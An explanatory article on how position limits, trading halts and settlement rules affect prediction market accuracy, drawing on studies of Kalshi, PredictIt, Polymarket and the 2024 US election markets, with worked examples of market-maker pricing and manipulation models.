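# How trading halts, position limits and resolution timing shape prediction market accuracy

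## How a prediction market turns trades into a probability

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts about whether something will happen. The usual kind, an event contract, pays $1 if a stated event happens and $0 if it does not. A buyer who pays 32 cents apiece for many such contracts breaks even if the events happen 32% of the time, which is why people read the price as a probability. In 1988, a market on a computer network at the University of Iowa forecast the vote shares in the US presidential election better than opinion polls did.

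How far an outsider can trust a market price as a probability depends partly on the exchange's rules, and four matter most. A position limit caps how much one trader may stake. A trading halt pauses trading, and the trading close ends it. The resolution and settlement rules set how and when the outcome is decided and the winners are paid.

Two exchanges dominate the business. The US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), licensed Kalshi in November 2020. Polymarket opened the same year and settles its trades on a blockchain. Kalshi alone handled about $142 billion of trading in the third quarter of 2026, according to *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood's Q3 Earnings* (Gouker, 2026). About $68 billion of that was parlays, bets that pay only if several things all happen. Civic forecasting is a small part of the business. *How the 2026 Midterms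 Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde, 2026) counted $2.7 billion of trading on the 2026 US elections across both exchanges. In Kalshi's data up to April 2025, the median contract had attracted $8,982.

### The life of one contract

That last figure comes from *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026), which also shows the state of one Kalshi market on 7 May 2025, six days before the US government published the April inflation rate. One contract in that market paid $1 if consumer prices rose by more than 0.3% in April.

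Kalshi's staff or a customer suggests such a contract, and the exchange then reviews it, according to Kalshi's *What is the market life cycle*. The regulator doesn't have to approve it. An exchange can instead certify in writing that the contract complies with the law, as long as the regulator receives the certification at least one business day before listing (CFTC, Federal Register, 2026). Exchanges listed about five event contracts a year between 2006 and 2020, and certified about 1,600 in 2025. The contract's terms name the event and the source used to determine the outcome, which here is the official inflation release.

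Trading then opens, and any position limit applies from the first order. If Kalshi pauses the market, nobody can trade until it reactivates the contract. When it does, it cancels all resting orders (offers waiting for a taker), so quoting restarts from an empty book. Kalshi's *Market lifecycle* also provides for closing a market early and for reopening a closed one by moving its closing time into the future.

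After the close, Kalshi accepts no new orders and waits for the data. Kalshi's *Market Outcomes* puts the usual wait at one hour to more than twelve. The exchange's own markets team decides the result, as DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)* reports, and treats a trader's request to settle only as a suggestion. Traders can then challenge the result until a timer runs out. If a challenge leads Kalshi to change the result, the timer restarts. For hard cases, the rulebook provides for an Outcome Review Committee, drawn from the company's board, whose ruling is binding. Kalshi pays the holder only after the timer runs out. The time from a trade to that payment is the trade's horizon, and the trader's money sits idle throughout.

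### Order books and automated market makers

Kalshi and Polymarket both use an order book, a public list of offers. Traders who post offers are makers, and traders who accept them are takers. On 7 May the cheapest Yes on the inflation contract cost 32 cents and the cheapest No cost 72 cents. An offer to sell No at 72 cents is equivalent to a bid to buy Yes at 28 cents, so the best bid for Yes was 28 cents and the best offer was 32 cents. The 4-cent difference is the spread, which is why the Yes and No prices sum to $1.04 instead of $1. Kalshi's website displayed 28%, the price of the last trade, while the midpoint between the bid and the offer was 30%.

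Only $33.60 worth of Yes was on offer at 32 cents, compared with $3,336 worth at 33 cents. Buying everything at 32 cents would have raised the best offer by a cent, and raising it another cent would have cost about a hundred times as much.

Polymarket can create new contracts by matching bids from two buyers, as *The Anatomy of Polymarket* (Tsang and Yang, 2026) describes. If one trader bids 70 cents for Yes and another bids 30 cents for No, the exchange holds their combined $1 and issues one Yes share and one No share. Anyone who holds one of each can redeem the pair for $1. If a pair sells for more than $1, an arbitrageur (someone who trades on price gaps alone) can create pairs and sell them. If it sells for less, they can buy pairs and redeem them. Either trade pushes the sum of the two prices back towards $1.

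An order book fails when nobody else turns up. The economist Robin Hanson's answer was an automated market maker, a formula that always quotes a price. It is called the logarithmic market scoring rule. Let q_Y and q_N be the numbers of Yes and No contracts it has sold so far, and let b be a constant that the operator picks. The price of Yes is

p = e^(q_Y/b) / (e^(q_Y/b) + e^(q_N/b))

and a purchase costs the change in the quantity b × ln(e^(q_Y/b) + e^(q_N/b)). Take b = 100 and a fresh market, where both counts are zero and the price is 50 cents. A trader who buys 40 Yes contracts pays $21.99, about 55 cents each, and leaves the price at 59.9 cents. A larger b makes the price harder to move and exposes the operator to a larger loss, which can never exceed b × ln 2, or $69.31 in this example.

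The logarithmic market scoring rule is named for how it rewards traders. Someone who moves the price from p₀ to p earns b × ln(p/p₀) if the event happens and b × ln((1−p)/(1−p₀)) if it does not. These earnings measure how much the new forecast improves on the old one on a logarithmic scale. The operator's possible loss is in effect a subsidy for better forecasts. Polymarket's older markets on numerical ranges, which are no longer active, typically ran on an automated market maker.

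### How information gets into the price

Suppose the trader in that example believes the event has a 70% chance. After 40 contracts the price is still only 59.9 cents, so buying more looks profitable until the price reaches 70 cents and matches the trader's belief. By then the trader has spent $51.08 on 84.7 contracts and expects them to pay $59.31. A $20 cap would have stopped the buying at 59 cents, so the price would reflect only part of the trader's information. Position limits therefore change how much each trader's belief affects the price.

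In an order book, the counterparty is a person or firm that can lose money to better-informed traders. Economists call this loss adverse selection. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, recounts the standard treatment by Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in which a dealer sets separate buying and selling prices, and the spread between them compensates for trades with better-informed customers.

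For example, a market maker might start by giving an event a 50% chance and trading a contract that pays $1 if it happens. Of every 100 orders, 10 come from traders who already know the outcome and 90 from people who buy or sell at random. If the event is going to happen, about 55 of the 100 orders will be purchases; if not, about 45 will be. A purchase therefore raises the maker's estimate to 55%, and a sale lowers it to 45%. The maker offers to sell at 55 cents and buy at 45, because selling for less or buying for more would lose money on average. After each order, the maker updates the estimate and adjusts both prices. Over many orders, the price comes to reflect what the informed traders know, even though nobody can tell which orders are theirs.

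Each informed trader gains 45 cents, $4.50 in all, which is exactly what the other ninety lose between them. Those losses pay for whatever research the informed traders did. If 50 in every 100 traders were informed, the quotes would spread to 25 and 75 cents. If all of them were, the market would shut, because the market maker could not trade without losing money. A market full of well-informed people is therefore not automatically a good market, and the rules on halts and closing times matter most when the share of informed traders jumps.

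Each order moves the price less when more people trade. Tsang and Yang estimated how far a given flow of orders moved prices in Polymarket's 2024 presidential market. Their coefficient fell from about 0.518 in the early months to 0.01 by October.

Kalshi's records only partly fit the textbook picture, because the typical taker there looks more like an uninformed trader than an informed one. Bürgi and colleagues found an average return of −9.64% for makers and −31.46% for takers, whereas makers would do worse than takers if most takers were informed. Both averages can be negative because they count every contract equally, and cheap contracts lose a large fraction of their price. They attribute the gap to self-selection, in which people with more extreme beliefs accept the posted price while others wait for a better one.

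### Measuring accuracy

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower scores are better. If three contracts are priced at 80, 30 and 60 cents and only the first pays out, the squared errors are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.36, which average 0.163. Forecasting 50% every time would score 0.25.

Prices are calibrated if events priced at 30% happen about 30% of the time, but calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. If 30 of 100 events will happen, a forecaster who gives every event a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21. A second forecaster gives 50 of the events a 10% chance and the other 50 a 50% chance. If 5 events in the first group and 25 in the second happen, this forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but has a better Brier score, 0.17, because the forecasts separate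 the more likely events from the less likely ones.

Kalshi's prices are fairly well calibrated, with a persistent flaw among cheap contracts. Across more than 300,000 prices, Bürgi and colleagues found that contracts won roughly as often as their prices implied, but cheap ones won too rarely and expensive ones slightly too often, a pattern economists call the favourite–longshot bias. The error is small in probability terms but causes large percentage losses on cheap contracts. A 5-cent contract that wins 3% of the time loses 40% of the stake on average, and buyers of contracts under 10 cents lost an average of more than 60%.

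In the same data, the average error shrinks each day as the close approaches and drops steeply on the last day. That error is the absolute difference between price and outcome, a measure that can favor overconfident forecasts. If an event has a true chance of 70%, a forecast of 70% has an expected absolute error of 0.42, while a forecast of 100% has one of 0.30. The Brier score, which squares the difference, correctly ranks the 70% forecast as better, at 0.21 against 0.30. Still, the drop is what one would expect as news arrives, so a comparison of two exchanges is fair only at the same length of time before the outcome. Otherwise a rule that merely keeps trading open for longer will appear to improve forecasts.

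A single correct forecast is very weak evidence that a market is accurate. Kalshi's traders gave Donald Trump a high chance of winning the 2024 election when most polls pointed to a toss-up, and he won. Suppose the market had said 60% and the polls 50%. Trump's win was then only 1.2 times as likely under the market's forecast as under the polls'. Someone who began undecided between the two forecasts should end up about 55% confident in the market's. Even if the market's 60% were correct in every contest, it would take about 150 such contests, on average, to build odds of 20 to 1 in its favour. Contracts settled by the same event can't be counted as separate contests, and one inflation release settles many contracts at once, each for a different inflation threshold.

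### Manipulation, and what US law requires

Price manipulation is trading to move a contract's price away from the probability the trader believes is correct, for instance to make a candidate look like the likely winner. It damages the forecast directly, but it costs the manipulator money, since anyone who notices can take the other side at a good price.

Outcome manipulation is changing the event itself, or the number that decides it, to win the bet. The price may still end up accurate, because a person who can bring the event about buys Yes, the price rises, the event happens, and the Brier score improves. The harm falls on other traders and on the world outside the market. In March 2026 CFTC staff asked exchanges to consider whether some contracts carry a heightened risk of manipulation, including those that depend on the action of one person or a small group, according to Davis Wright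 Tremaine's *CFTC Issues Staff Advisory and Advanced Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Prediction Markets* (2026).

Settlement manipulation is the form of outcome manipulation open to anyone with enough capital. For example, someone holding a contract that pays if bitcoin ends the hour above a certain level can buy bitcoin near the end of the hour to push its price above that level. Kalshi settles its cryptocurrency contracts on an average of second-by-second prices over the last minute, after discarding the highest fifth and lowest fifth of those prices, so a single spike has little effect.

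The U.S. Code's *Designation of boards of trade as contract markets* sets out core principles for licensed exchanges. Core Principle 3 allows an exchange to list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation. Core Principle 4 requires it to prevent manipulation, price distortion and disruptions of settlement through surveillance that includes real-time trade monitoring. Core Principle 5 requires position limits or position accountability (a threshold above which a trader must answer to the exchange) for speculators, "as is necessary and appropriate". Another principle gives the exchange emergency power to suspend trading. The CFTC can also bar contracts on subjects such as war, terrorism and assassination as contrary to the public interest. It approved a final rule on such contracts on 4 December 2026, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts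 Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026).

The qualifier in Core Principle 5 leaves much undecided. The Iowa market and PredictIt, a later US exchange, operated with caps on stakes, while Kalshi's licence lets it operate without them. In its March 2026 notice, the CFTC was still asking the public whether event contracts should have position limits.

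## How position limits change whose opinion sets the price

### The limits in force

The Iowa Electronic Markets, the university exchange that grew out of the 1988 experiment, limited each trader to a total investment of $500, according to Crane and Strumpf's *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026). For most of its history, PredictIt limited each trader to $850 per contract. It operates under a no-action letter, in which CFTC staff promise not to recommend enforcement as long as the exchange meets stated conditions. PredictIt's *Why is there a $3,500 limit to how much I can buy* lists the cap as one of those conditions.

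PredictIt's position limit rose from $850 to its present $3,500 in July 2025, and a separate cap of 5,000 traders per contract ended (Bloomberg Law, *PredictIt Says It Can Expand Political Trades With CFTC Deal*, 2025). The staff letter, CFTC (2025), sets the new limit at the most an individual may give a federal candidate, an amount the Federal Election Commission adjusts for inflation every two years. According to FindKnowDo's *CFTC Modifies Relief for Academic Prediction Market*, the staff reasoned that the cap on traders could distort the data and that the limit on stakes would still keep the market "small-scale". Nobody seems to have chosen either dollar limit to make prices more accurate.

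Bürgi and colleagues write that Kalshi's licence lets it operate without limits on stakes, while *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) describes newer exchanges as setting a limit for each contract, sometimes of several million dollars. Both can be right, because Core Principle 5 lets a licensed exchange operate without a blanket limit and still set one for a particular contract. Kalshi did this when it proposed contracts on control of Congress in 2023. The terms allowed an individual $125,000, or $250,000 with a demonstrated need to hedge, according to Chougule, Pidot and Sia (2023) in *Coalition for Political Forecasting response to CFTC’s request for public comments*. The typical Kalshi contract attracts too little trading for a limit of that size to restrict traders.

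Crane and Strumpf classify Polymarket as having no position limits. The British exchange Betfair has none either. In October 2024, one Polymarket trader used several accounts to build a position on Donald Trump that press reports put at more than $30 million.

In its notice of 12 March 2026, the CFTC asked the public 40 questions and allowed 45 days for replies. MoFo's *CFTC Issues Notable Prediction Markets Advisory and Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) lists the subjects, which include how the core principles, including those on position limits, should apply to event contracts. The December rule concerns barred subjects such as war, and the statute's loose wording still governs position limits.

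### Equal stakes turn the price into a head count

Suppose every trader has the same sum to stake and puts all of it on whichever side looks underpriced. Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, worked out the price at which such a market clears. Let the price of Yes be p, so that No costs 1 − p, and let s be the share of traders who think the event more likely than p. Each of them spends y dollars on Yes and gets y/p contracts. Everyone else spends y dollars on No and gets y/(1 − p) contracts. The exchange issues Yes and No in pairs, so the two totals must match:

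s/p = (1 − s)/(1 − p)

The only solution is s = p, meaning the price equals the share of traders who think the contract is underpriced. At 33 cents, a third of the traders think Yes is underpriced and two thirds think it is overpriced. The two sides balance because a dollar buys twice as many Yes contracts as No contracts.

This price is only a loose guide to the traders' average belief. That average is lowest when the share p who buy Yes put the probability just above p and everyone else thinks the event is impossible, which gives p × p, or p². It is highest when the buyers are certain and everyone else puts the probability just below p, which gives p + (1 − p) × p, or 2p − p². A price of 50 cents is therefore compatible with an average belief anywhere from 25% to 75%.

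At a price of 5 cents, the average belief could be anywhere from 0.25% to 9.75%. That range is narrow in percentage points, and Manski calls prices near zero or one very informative about the average belief. But the top of the range is 39 times the bottom, and for a rare event the ratio often matters more.

Learning from the price does not correct it. If each trader moves their estimate part of the way towards the price, anyone who thought Yes was underpriced still thinks so, if less strongly, and still stakes everything, so the price does not change.

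The obvious weak point is the assumption that people bet everything they have on a small disagreement. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replaced it with traders who maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth, a policy that gamblers call Kelly betting. A trader with wealth y and belief q then buys

y × (q − p) / (p × (1 − p))

contracts, where a negative number means buying No. The bet grows with the disagreement and with the trader's wealth. Setting total purchases of Yes equal to total purchases of No gives a price equal to the average belief, with each belief weighted by its holder's wealth.

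Wolfers and Zitzewitz also tried other attitudes to risk. When beliefs were spread over a range of ten percentage points, the price usually came within about a point of the average belief. Manski's all-or-nothing bettors produced the largest gaps between the two. The price also seemed close to the average belief in a real case. On the eve of the 2004 US presidential election, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents, and about 62% of people polled thought Bush was the likelier winner. Every belief distribution that Wolfers and Zitzewitz fitted to those two figures had an average close to 55%, well inside Manski's range of 30% to 80%.

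A binding cap recreates Manski's case, whatever the traders' attitude to risk. Suppose Yes trades at 5 cents. A Kelly bettor who puts the true chance at 1% stakes 80% of their bankroll on No, and one who puts it at 20% stakes about 16% on Yes. Under an $850 cap, the first reaches the limit with a bankroll of just over $1,060 and the second with about $5,380. Bettors with more than that stake exactly $850, so their effect on the price depends only on which side they take, not on their wealth or the strength of their opinion.

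The cap also stops the price from giving more weight to traders who have forecast well. When an event happens, a Kelly bettor's wealth is multiplied by their probability for it divided by the price. Two people with $1,000 each, one believing 80% and the other 40%, produce a price of 60%. If the event happens, the first has $1,333 and the second $667, so the first has twice the weight in the next contract's price. After many contracts, whoever has forecast best has most of the money and so most of the weight. With an $850 cap that binds on both, each still stakes $850 in the next contract, so their weights stay equal.

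### An unlikely event at 5 cents

Suppose five traders think an event has a 20% chance, 95 think it has a 1% chance, and each may stake up to $850. The five put up $4,250, which at 5 cents buys 85,000 Yes contracts. The 95 put up $80,750, which at 95 cents buys 85,000 No contracts. The market clears at 5%, although the average belief is 1.95%.

If one trader without a cap then puts $127,500 on No, the stake on No rises to $208,250 and the price falls to 2 cents, where each side again gets the same number of contracts, 212,500. Without this trader, it would take 150 more people betting $850 each, all believing the chance is under 2%, to move the price that far. The old limit of 5,000 traders per contract made even that impossible in a popular market. If 250 enthusiasts and 4,750 sceptics had filled the places, the price would have stayed at 5 cents.

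The cap is set in dollars, so it allows far more contracts on the cheaper side. At 5 cents, the old $850 cap let a Yes buyer hold 17,000 contracts and a No buyer only about 895, a ratio of 19 to 1. Raising the cap to $3,500 multiplied both numbers by about four and left the ratio unchanged, but the cap now limits fewer people. At 5 cents, the sceptical Kelly bettor now reaches it with a bankroll of $4,375 instead of $1,060.

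Correcting the price earns little for the risk and the wait, even for a trader with no position limit. If the trader with $127,500 also believes the probability is 1%, the expected gain is about $1,300, or 1%, and the trader must risk the full amount and lock it up until settlement. That wait can also leave unlikely events overpriced.

Fees matter as well, and their effects are easy to blame on a cap. *Understanding market functionality and trading success* (Schmitz and Rothschild, 2019) describes PredictIt's charges as 10% of the profit on each winning trade and 5% of everything a user withdraws. A sceptic who deposits $850, buys No at 95 cents and wins collects $894.74. The first fee reduces that to $890.26 and the second to $845.75, a loss of $4.25 on a correct bet. Someone who leaves the money on the exchange for many bets spreads the second fee across them, but at these prices a sceptic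 might stay away even without a cap.

Sethi (2016), in *Fee Structure Distortions in Prediction Markets*, found the same problem in PredictIt's market on which party would win the presidency. The last prices summed to 108%. Buying No on all three outcomes cost $1.96 and was sure to return $2.00 before fees. Because the exchange asked traders to post only their worst possible loss, the bundle also needed no money down before fees. But the 10% fee on profits removed the sure gain. If the No contract on the eventual winner cost n cents, the other two made a combined profit of 4 + n cents. The fee took a tenth of that, so the bundle lost money if n was above 36. Since each contract cost at most a dollar, at most one of the three could have cost less than 36 cents. The bundle therefore lost money in at least two of the three outcomes, and even a trader with unlimited funds would have left the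 gap alone.

In 2015 PredictIt changed its collateral rule but kept its $850 cap, which came close to an experiment on how much the cap distorted prices. Until then traders had to put up the full price of every No contract they bought, although only one contract in a set could lose. Schmitz and Rothschild added up the midpoints between bid and offer for all the candidates in the market on the Iowa Republican caucus. The sum should have been about $1, but it peaked above $2. On 1 December 2015 PredictIt began to require traders to put up only their worst possible loss, and the sum fell to between $1.10 and $1.20. Since the cap had not changed, most of the excess came from tied-up money. The cap and the fees account for the rest.

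In the best-known case of a capped exchange stuck at a strange price, PredictIt traders went on paying for a Trump victory after he had lost the 2020 presidential election. Asterisk's *Prediction Markets Have an Elections Problem* rejects the idea that the market was pricing in a real chance, perhaps 10%, that legal challenges would overturn the result, partly because of how a PredictIt market on the margin of victory was trading. Chougule and colleagues, writing for a group that campaigns to loosen the rules on political betting, blame the betting limits. They report that the ten largest bets on Betfair were all on Joe Biden, at least seven of them above $400,000, and that the biggest winners were people who took advantage of mispriced odds. Their account implies that Betfair's odds were also wrong for a while.

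Crane and Darrion Vinson's earlier study of the 2020 election, which Crane and Strumpf summarize, offers better evidence. A trader who trusted the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight and bet against PredictIt would have made money only on near-certain contracts, because fees and limits together kept the prices of those contracts below $1. In contests that were in doubt, PredictIt did better than FiveThirtyEight's model.

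Large position limits do not eliminate the overpricing of long shots. Kalshi's cheap contracts are overpriced too, though few traders there can be near a limit. Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, used 41.6 million Kalshi trades and found that traders systematically overbet Yes in markets that mostly settle No. A small cap makes the overpricing worse by shutting out people who would sell to these buyers, but many people like buying long shots whatever the limit.

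### Two rankings of the 2024 election markets

Two studies of the 2024 election rank the exchanges in opposite orders. The first, *Prediction Markets?* by Josh Clinton and TzuFeng Huang of Vanderbilt University, covers more than 2,500 political contracts on Iowa, PredictIt, Kalshi and Polymarket over the last five weeks of the campaign. PredictIt had a smaller position limit than Kalshi or Polymarket, and on the eve of the election 93% of its markets pointed to the right outcome, compared with 78% of Kalshi's and 67% of Polymarket's.

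Crane and Strumpf compared daily Brier scores in the national race from 7 October to 5 November. The four uncapped sources (Polymarket, Betfair, a consensus of British bookmakers, and Kalshi) scored between 0.166 and 0.185. Three poll-based forecasting models scored between 0.241 and 0.252. PredictIt, with its $850 cap, fell in between at 0.219.

The two studies measure different things. Clinton and Huang in effect count how often the price was on the right side of 50%. By that count, PredictIt's average price of 53% for a Trump win over the last month was as good as Polymarket's 59.5%, and a price of 51% is as good as one of 99%. With the Brier score, a correct forecast scores better the more confident it is.

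The mix of contracts matters even more. Kalshi's scores in the second study were 0.041 across all 56 state and district contests for president, 0.182 across the seven battleground states and 0.241 across 24 House districts. Its rules were the same in all three groups, but it looks more than four times as accurate in the first as in the second because most states were never in doubt. Polymarket and, to a lesser extent, Kalshi also listed what Clinton and Huang call niche events, such as a candidate's exact winning margin or whether he would say a particular word in a speech, and those markets were the least accurate.

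Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025) reports that when Clinton and Huang controlled for the type of contract, the difference in accuracy between Kalshi and Polymarket disappeared, and PredictIt remained more accurate than both. This is the best evidence that a small cap like PredictIt's does no great harm to accuracy. Markets with more trading were also no more accurate after controlling for the type of event, which counts against the view that money alone makes prices accurate. But these types are broad, and contracts within one can differ a good deal in how hard they are to predict. Comparing exchanges on the same contest on the same days would be more convincing.

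Crane and Strumpf can do that for a few contests. These are their Brier scores, where lower is better, for the national race and the two battleground states that PredictIt listed.

| Forecaster | National | Georgia | Wisconsin |
|---|---|---|---|
| PredictIt ($850 cap) | 0.219 | 0.125 | 0.261 |
| Kalshi | 0.185 | 0.118 | 0.245 |
| Polymarket | 0.166 | 0.108 | 0.229 |
| Betfair | 0.176 | 0.120 | 0.265 |
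| British bookmakers | 0.179 | 0.125 | 0.271 |
| *The Economist*'s model | 0.252 | 0.147 | 0.262 |

PredictIt's deficit is large in the national race and small or absent elsewhere. In Wisconsin it beat both Betfair and the bookmakers, and in Georgia it tied with the bookmakers. On the Arizona and Ohio Senate races, it scored 0.119 to Kalshi's 0.117. If the cap seriously harmed accuracy, the harm should appear in these contests too.

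The national figures cover a month of forecasts but only one result. Because Trump won, the ranking orders forecasters by the probability they gave him. If Kamala Harris had won, the order would have reversed, with a steady 59.5% on Trump scoring 0.354, PredictIt's 53% scoring 0.281 and a model at 50% scoring 0.25. Even if 59.5% were the right forecast every time, it would take about 350 separate contests on average to reach 20-to-1 odds in its favor over 53%, more than twice as many as for 60% over 50%.

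Crane and Strumpf acknowledge that state results do not add independent contests, since Trump won all seven battlegrounds on one national swing. They also acknowledge that the four uncapped prices are not independent forecasts, because traders on each exchange can see the prices on the others. Aktuğ and Torul (2026) studied nine platforms during the campaign and estimated that nearly 85% of new information reached prices first on Polymarket or Betfair, a measure known as price discovery. PredictIt's traders could see those prices too, so their 53% price still needs explaining.

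PredictIt's cap and its fees both help explain why traders didn't close the price gap with Polymarket. A PredictIt trader who trusted Polymarket's 59.5% could spend $850 on about 1,600 Trump contracts at 53 cents. After both fees, the expected profit is about $14 for someone who deposits the money, makes this one bet and withdraws. The actual contracts cost more than 53 cents, which would reduce that profit, because Crane and Strumpf scaled PredictIt's two prices down to sum to $1. A $50,000 limit would have allowed a larger bet but would not have raised the expected return per dollar.

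Clinton and Huang found that the Harris and Trump prices did not sum to $1 on 62 of the 65 days before the election, and that arbitrage opportunities became more common in the final two weeks. They also found different prices for identical contracts on different exchanges. Crane and Strumpf put Polymarket's average price for Trump 2.4 points above Kalshi's, though neither exchange had a small cap. Traders can't profit from a gap smaller than the cost of trading it, so the size of a gap matters more than the number of days it appears.

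### Which traders carry the weight

Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that prices between about 20 and 80 cents stay very close to the traders' average belief. A position cap can still do harm in a close race, because that average can be wrong and the cap removes one way for the market to correct it.

Crane and Strumpf treat the price as an average of traders' beliefs, weighted by the dollars each trader commits. Suppose 1,000 casual traders stake $50 each and, out of loyalty, give their candidate a 70% chance, while ten professionals who have studied the race say 50%. If each professional stakes $100,000, the price is 51%. If a position limit holds every trader to $850, the price is 67%, close to the casual traders' estimate, because the limit reduces only the professionals' stakes.

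The marginal-trader hypothesis holds that the average participant is biased but a small group of active, unbiased traders sets the price. Robert Forsythe and colleagues proposed it in 1992 to explain why the Iowa market forecast so well even though its traders were so unlike the electorate.

Crane and Strumpf studied Kalshi's records of individual traders in the month before the 2024 election. Traders with more than 5,000 trades made up 0.2% of users and 79% of volume. People who traded only once put 73% of their money on Harris and lost 56% of what they staked. Among people with up to ten trades, those from more Republican areas leaned more towards Republican contracts. Among those with more than 100 trades, who supplied 93% of the volume, there was no such link once traders were weighted by dollars. In places that voted more than three to one for either party, the gap in this lean between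 Republican and Democratic areas was 31 points among people who traded once and 37 among those with two to ten trades. Among the most active group it was −2.5 points, which is not statistically different from zero.

Crane and Strumpf studied a capped exchange, PredictIt, using data from its 2016 market on Trump against Hillary Clinton that recorded traders' party registration. Registered Republicans put 58% of their shares on Trump, and registered Democrats put 36% of theirs on him. Crane and Strumpf argue that the $850 cap stops any trader from taking a large enough position to outweigh the partisans. The market favoured Clinton, with Trump at 22 cents the day before the election.

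The contrast is suggestive, but it rests on only 178 registered Democrats and 61 registered Republicans. The PredictIt data also cover the whole campaign and count shares instead of dollars. And the 22-point gap is smaller than the gap among casual Kalshi traders in one-sided areas, so PredictIt's traders may not have been unusually partisan. PredictIt did, however, lack Kalshi's heavy traders.

The cap probably affected people who never opened an account more than it affected those who traded. Schmitz and Rothschild found that the average trader put a total of only $156 at risk across the two Iowa caucus markets of 2016, so the cap was irrelevant for most. A few people did hit it, since the worst losses in each market, about $1,700, are what someone would lose by filling the cap on two contracts. Schmitz and Rothschild conclude that no institution could justify the fixed cost of entering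 a market with such low limits and high fees, so the cap alone may not have kept institutions away.

A position limit also caps only what someone holds, so a market maker who buys and sells all day can trade a large volume without ever holding more than $850. On Kalshi, among traders with more than 100 trades, those who held both sides of the presidential contracts supplied four-fifths of the volume. They paid about fair prices, winning 50.7% of positions bought at an average of 51.4 cents. A cap would let them keep quoting prices but stop them from betting heavily against a price they thought was wrong.

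The hypothesis that good traders set the price came from a market with a $500 limit, which casts some doubt on the view that caps prevent them from doing so. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* points out that much of the evidence for prediction markets' accuracy comes from Iowa and PredictIt, which kept each trader's stake small. Active traders there evidently moved prices with very little money. They may have needed less because everyone else was limited too, and in a market where casual stakes average about $100, a few dozen people at the cap can have a substantial effect on the price.

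Traders who bet more don't always know more. In the PredictIt caucus data, traders with more money at stake did not reliably earn better returns, and knowing the cheapest way to place a given bet mattered more. On Kalshi, the heaviest traders did best, but those who bet mainly on one side bet mainly on Trump, and one election can't separate their skill from luck. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) finds that large trades in Kalshi's political markets are associated with more compression, meaning prices closer to 50% than the results justify. It suggests that position limits might in principle reduce this, but does not recommend them because large trades may also carry information.

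Removing only the cap would show its effect on prices more clearly than comparing exchanges does. PredictIt's July 2025 change comes close, but it raised the stake limit and dropped the limit on the number of traders at the same time. Crane and Strumpf cite a 2026 working paper by Eric Zitzewitz, *Limits to Arbitrage and Prediction Market Efficiency*, that studies how the cap affects PredictIt's prices. The November 2026 midterms were the first national elections after the change. A useful study of them would compare PredictIt's accuracy with that of uncapped exchanges for each race and day. It would also score contracts near 5 and 95 cents separately from close contests, because a cap lets sceptics sell much less at those prices.

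## Whether position limits stop attempts to push the price

A campaign that wants its candidate to look like a winner can buy the candidate's contracts at a price it believes is too high. A cap on stakes would limit this buying, but the economists Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea argue that such a buyer can make prices more accurate on average, as long as nothing restrains the traders on the other side.

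### Why a manipulator can improve the price

*A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) starts from a 1985 model by Albert Kyle. In the model, a dealer and the traders start with the same estimate of a contract's value. An informed trader then learns the true value and places an order. Other people place orders for reasons unrelated to the value, which economists call noise. The dealer sees only the total of all the orders and moves the price according to how much information that total probably contains. The informed trader profits because the noise hides their order.

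Hanson and Oprea add a manipulator who wants the price near some target and will lose money to move it there. The manipulator's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance between the price and the target. Nobody else knows the target for certain, but they may have a fair idea of it. If everyone expects the manipulator to buy 5,000 contracts, the dealer subtracts 5,000 from the total before setting the price, so the expected buying doesn't move it. The unpredictable part of the manipulator's order acts as extra noise, which lets informed traders place larger orders without giving themselves away. Research therefore becomes more profitable, and more people do it.

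An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Let σ_v be the typical amount by which research changes the estimate (its standard deviation), and σ_u the typical net size of the noise orders. When N traders have done the same research, each expects to earn

σ_v × σ_u / ((N + 1) × √N)

and the typical pricing error falls to σ_v / √(N + 1). Suppose σ_v is 10 cents, σ_u is 10,000 contracts and the research costs $400. One researcher earns $500. With two, each would earn only $236, so one person does the work and the typical error is 7.1 cents. Now a manipulator with an unpredictable target raises the noise to 30,000 contracts. Three researchers can earn $433 each, while a fourth would cut that to $300. Three people do the research, and the error falls to 5 cents. The manipulator's losses have paid for the improvement.

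Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *Rah Price Manipulators* separates this average effect from the effect of a particular order. Any single purchase by a manipulator still pushes the price up and can mislead anyone who reads it that day. The gain in accuracy comes earlier, because people who expect manipulators in the market prepare to bet against them. Hanson makes this claim on the condition that "most anyone can play". An early draft of the paper, Hanson and Oprea (2004), *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy*, also assumes risk-neutral traders, who care only about expected profit.

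A position limit breaks that condition. In the example, each of the three researchers would typically trade about 17,300 contracts, which cost some $8,700 at 50 cents. An $850 cap limits each of them to 1,700 contracts. Research reveals an average gap of about 8 cents between the estimate and the true value, so a capped researcher earns at most about $136, no matter how much the manipulator is losing. The research costs $400, so nobody does it, and the typical error goes back to 10 cents. The cap also limits the manipulator to 1,700 contracts, which is small compared with the 10,000 contracts of noise trading. But the price is less accurate than it was without the cap, when the manipulator could trade freely.

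The harm depends on research costing money. If anyone can look up the relevant facts for free, for instance in published polls, a manipulator limited to $850 faces any number of other people who can each stake $850. The cap then reduces accuracy only slightly and still restrains a lone rich manipulator. Much of the disagreement over caps is about whether research costs money in a given market.

### Laboratory markets

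Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006) studied manipulation in a laboratory market, where the experimenter knows the right answer and which traders have a reason to distort the price. They paid some traders a bonus that depended on the median trading price. The bonuses did not make prices less accurate. The other traders allowed for the bias by changing the prices at which they would accept a trade.

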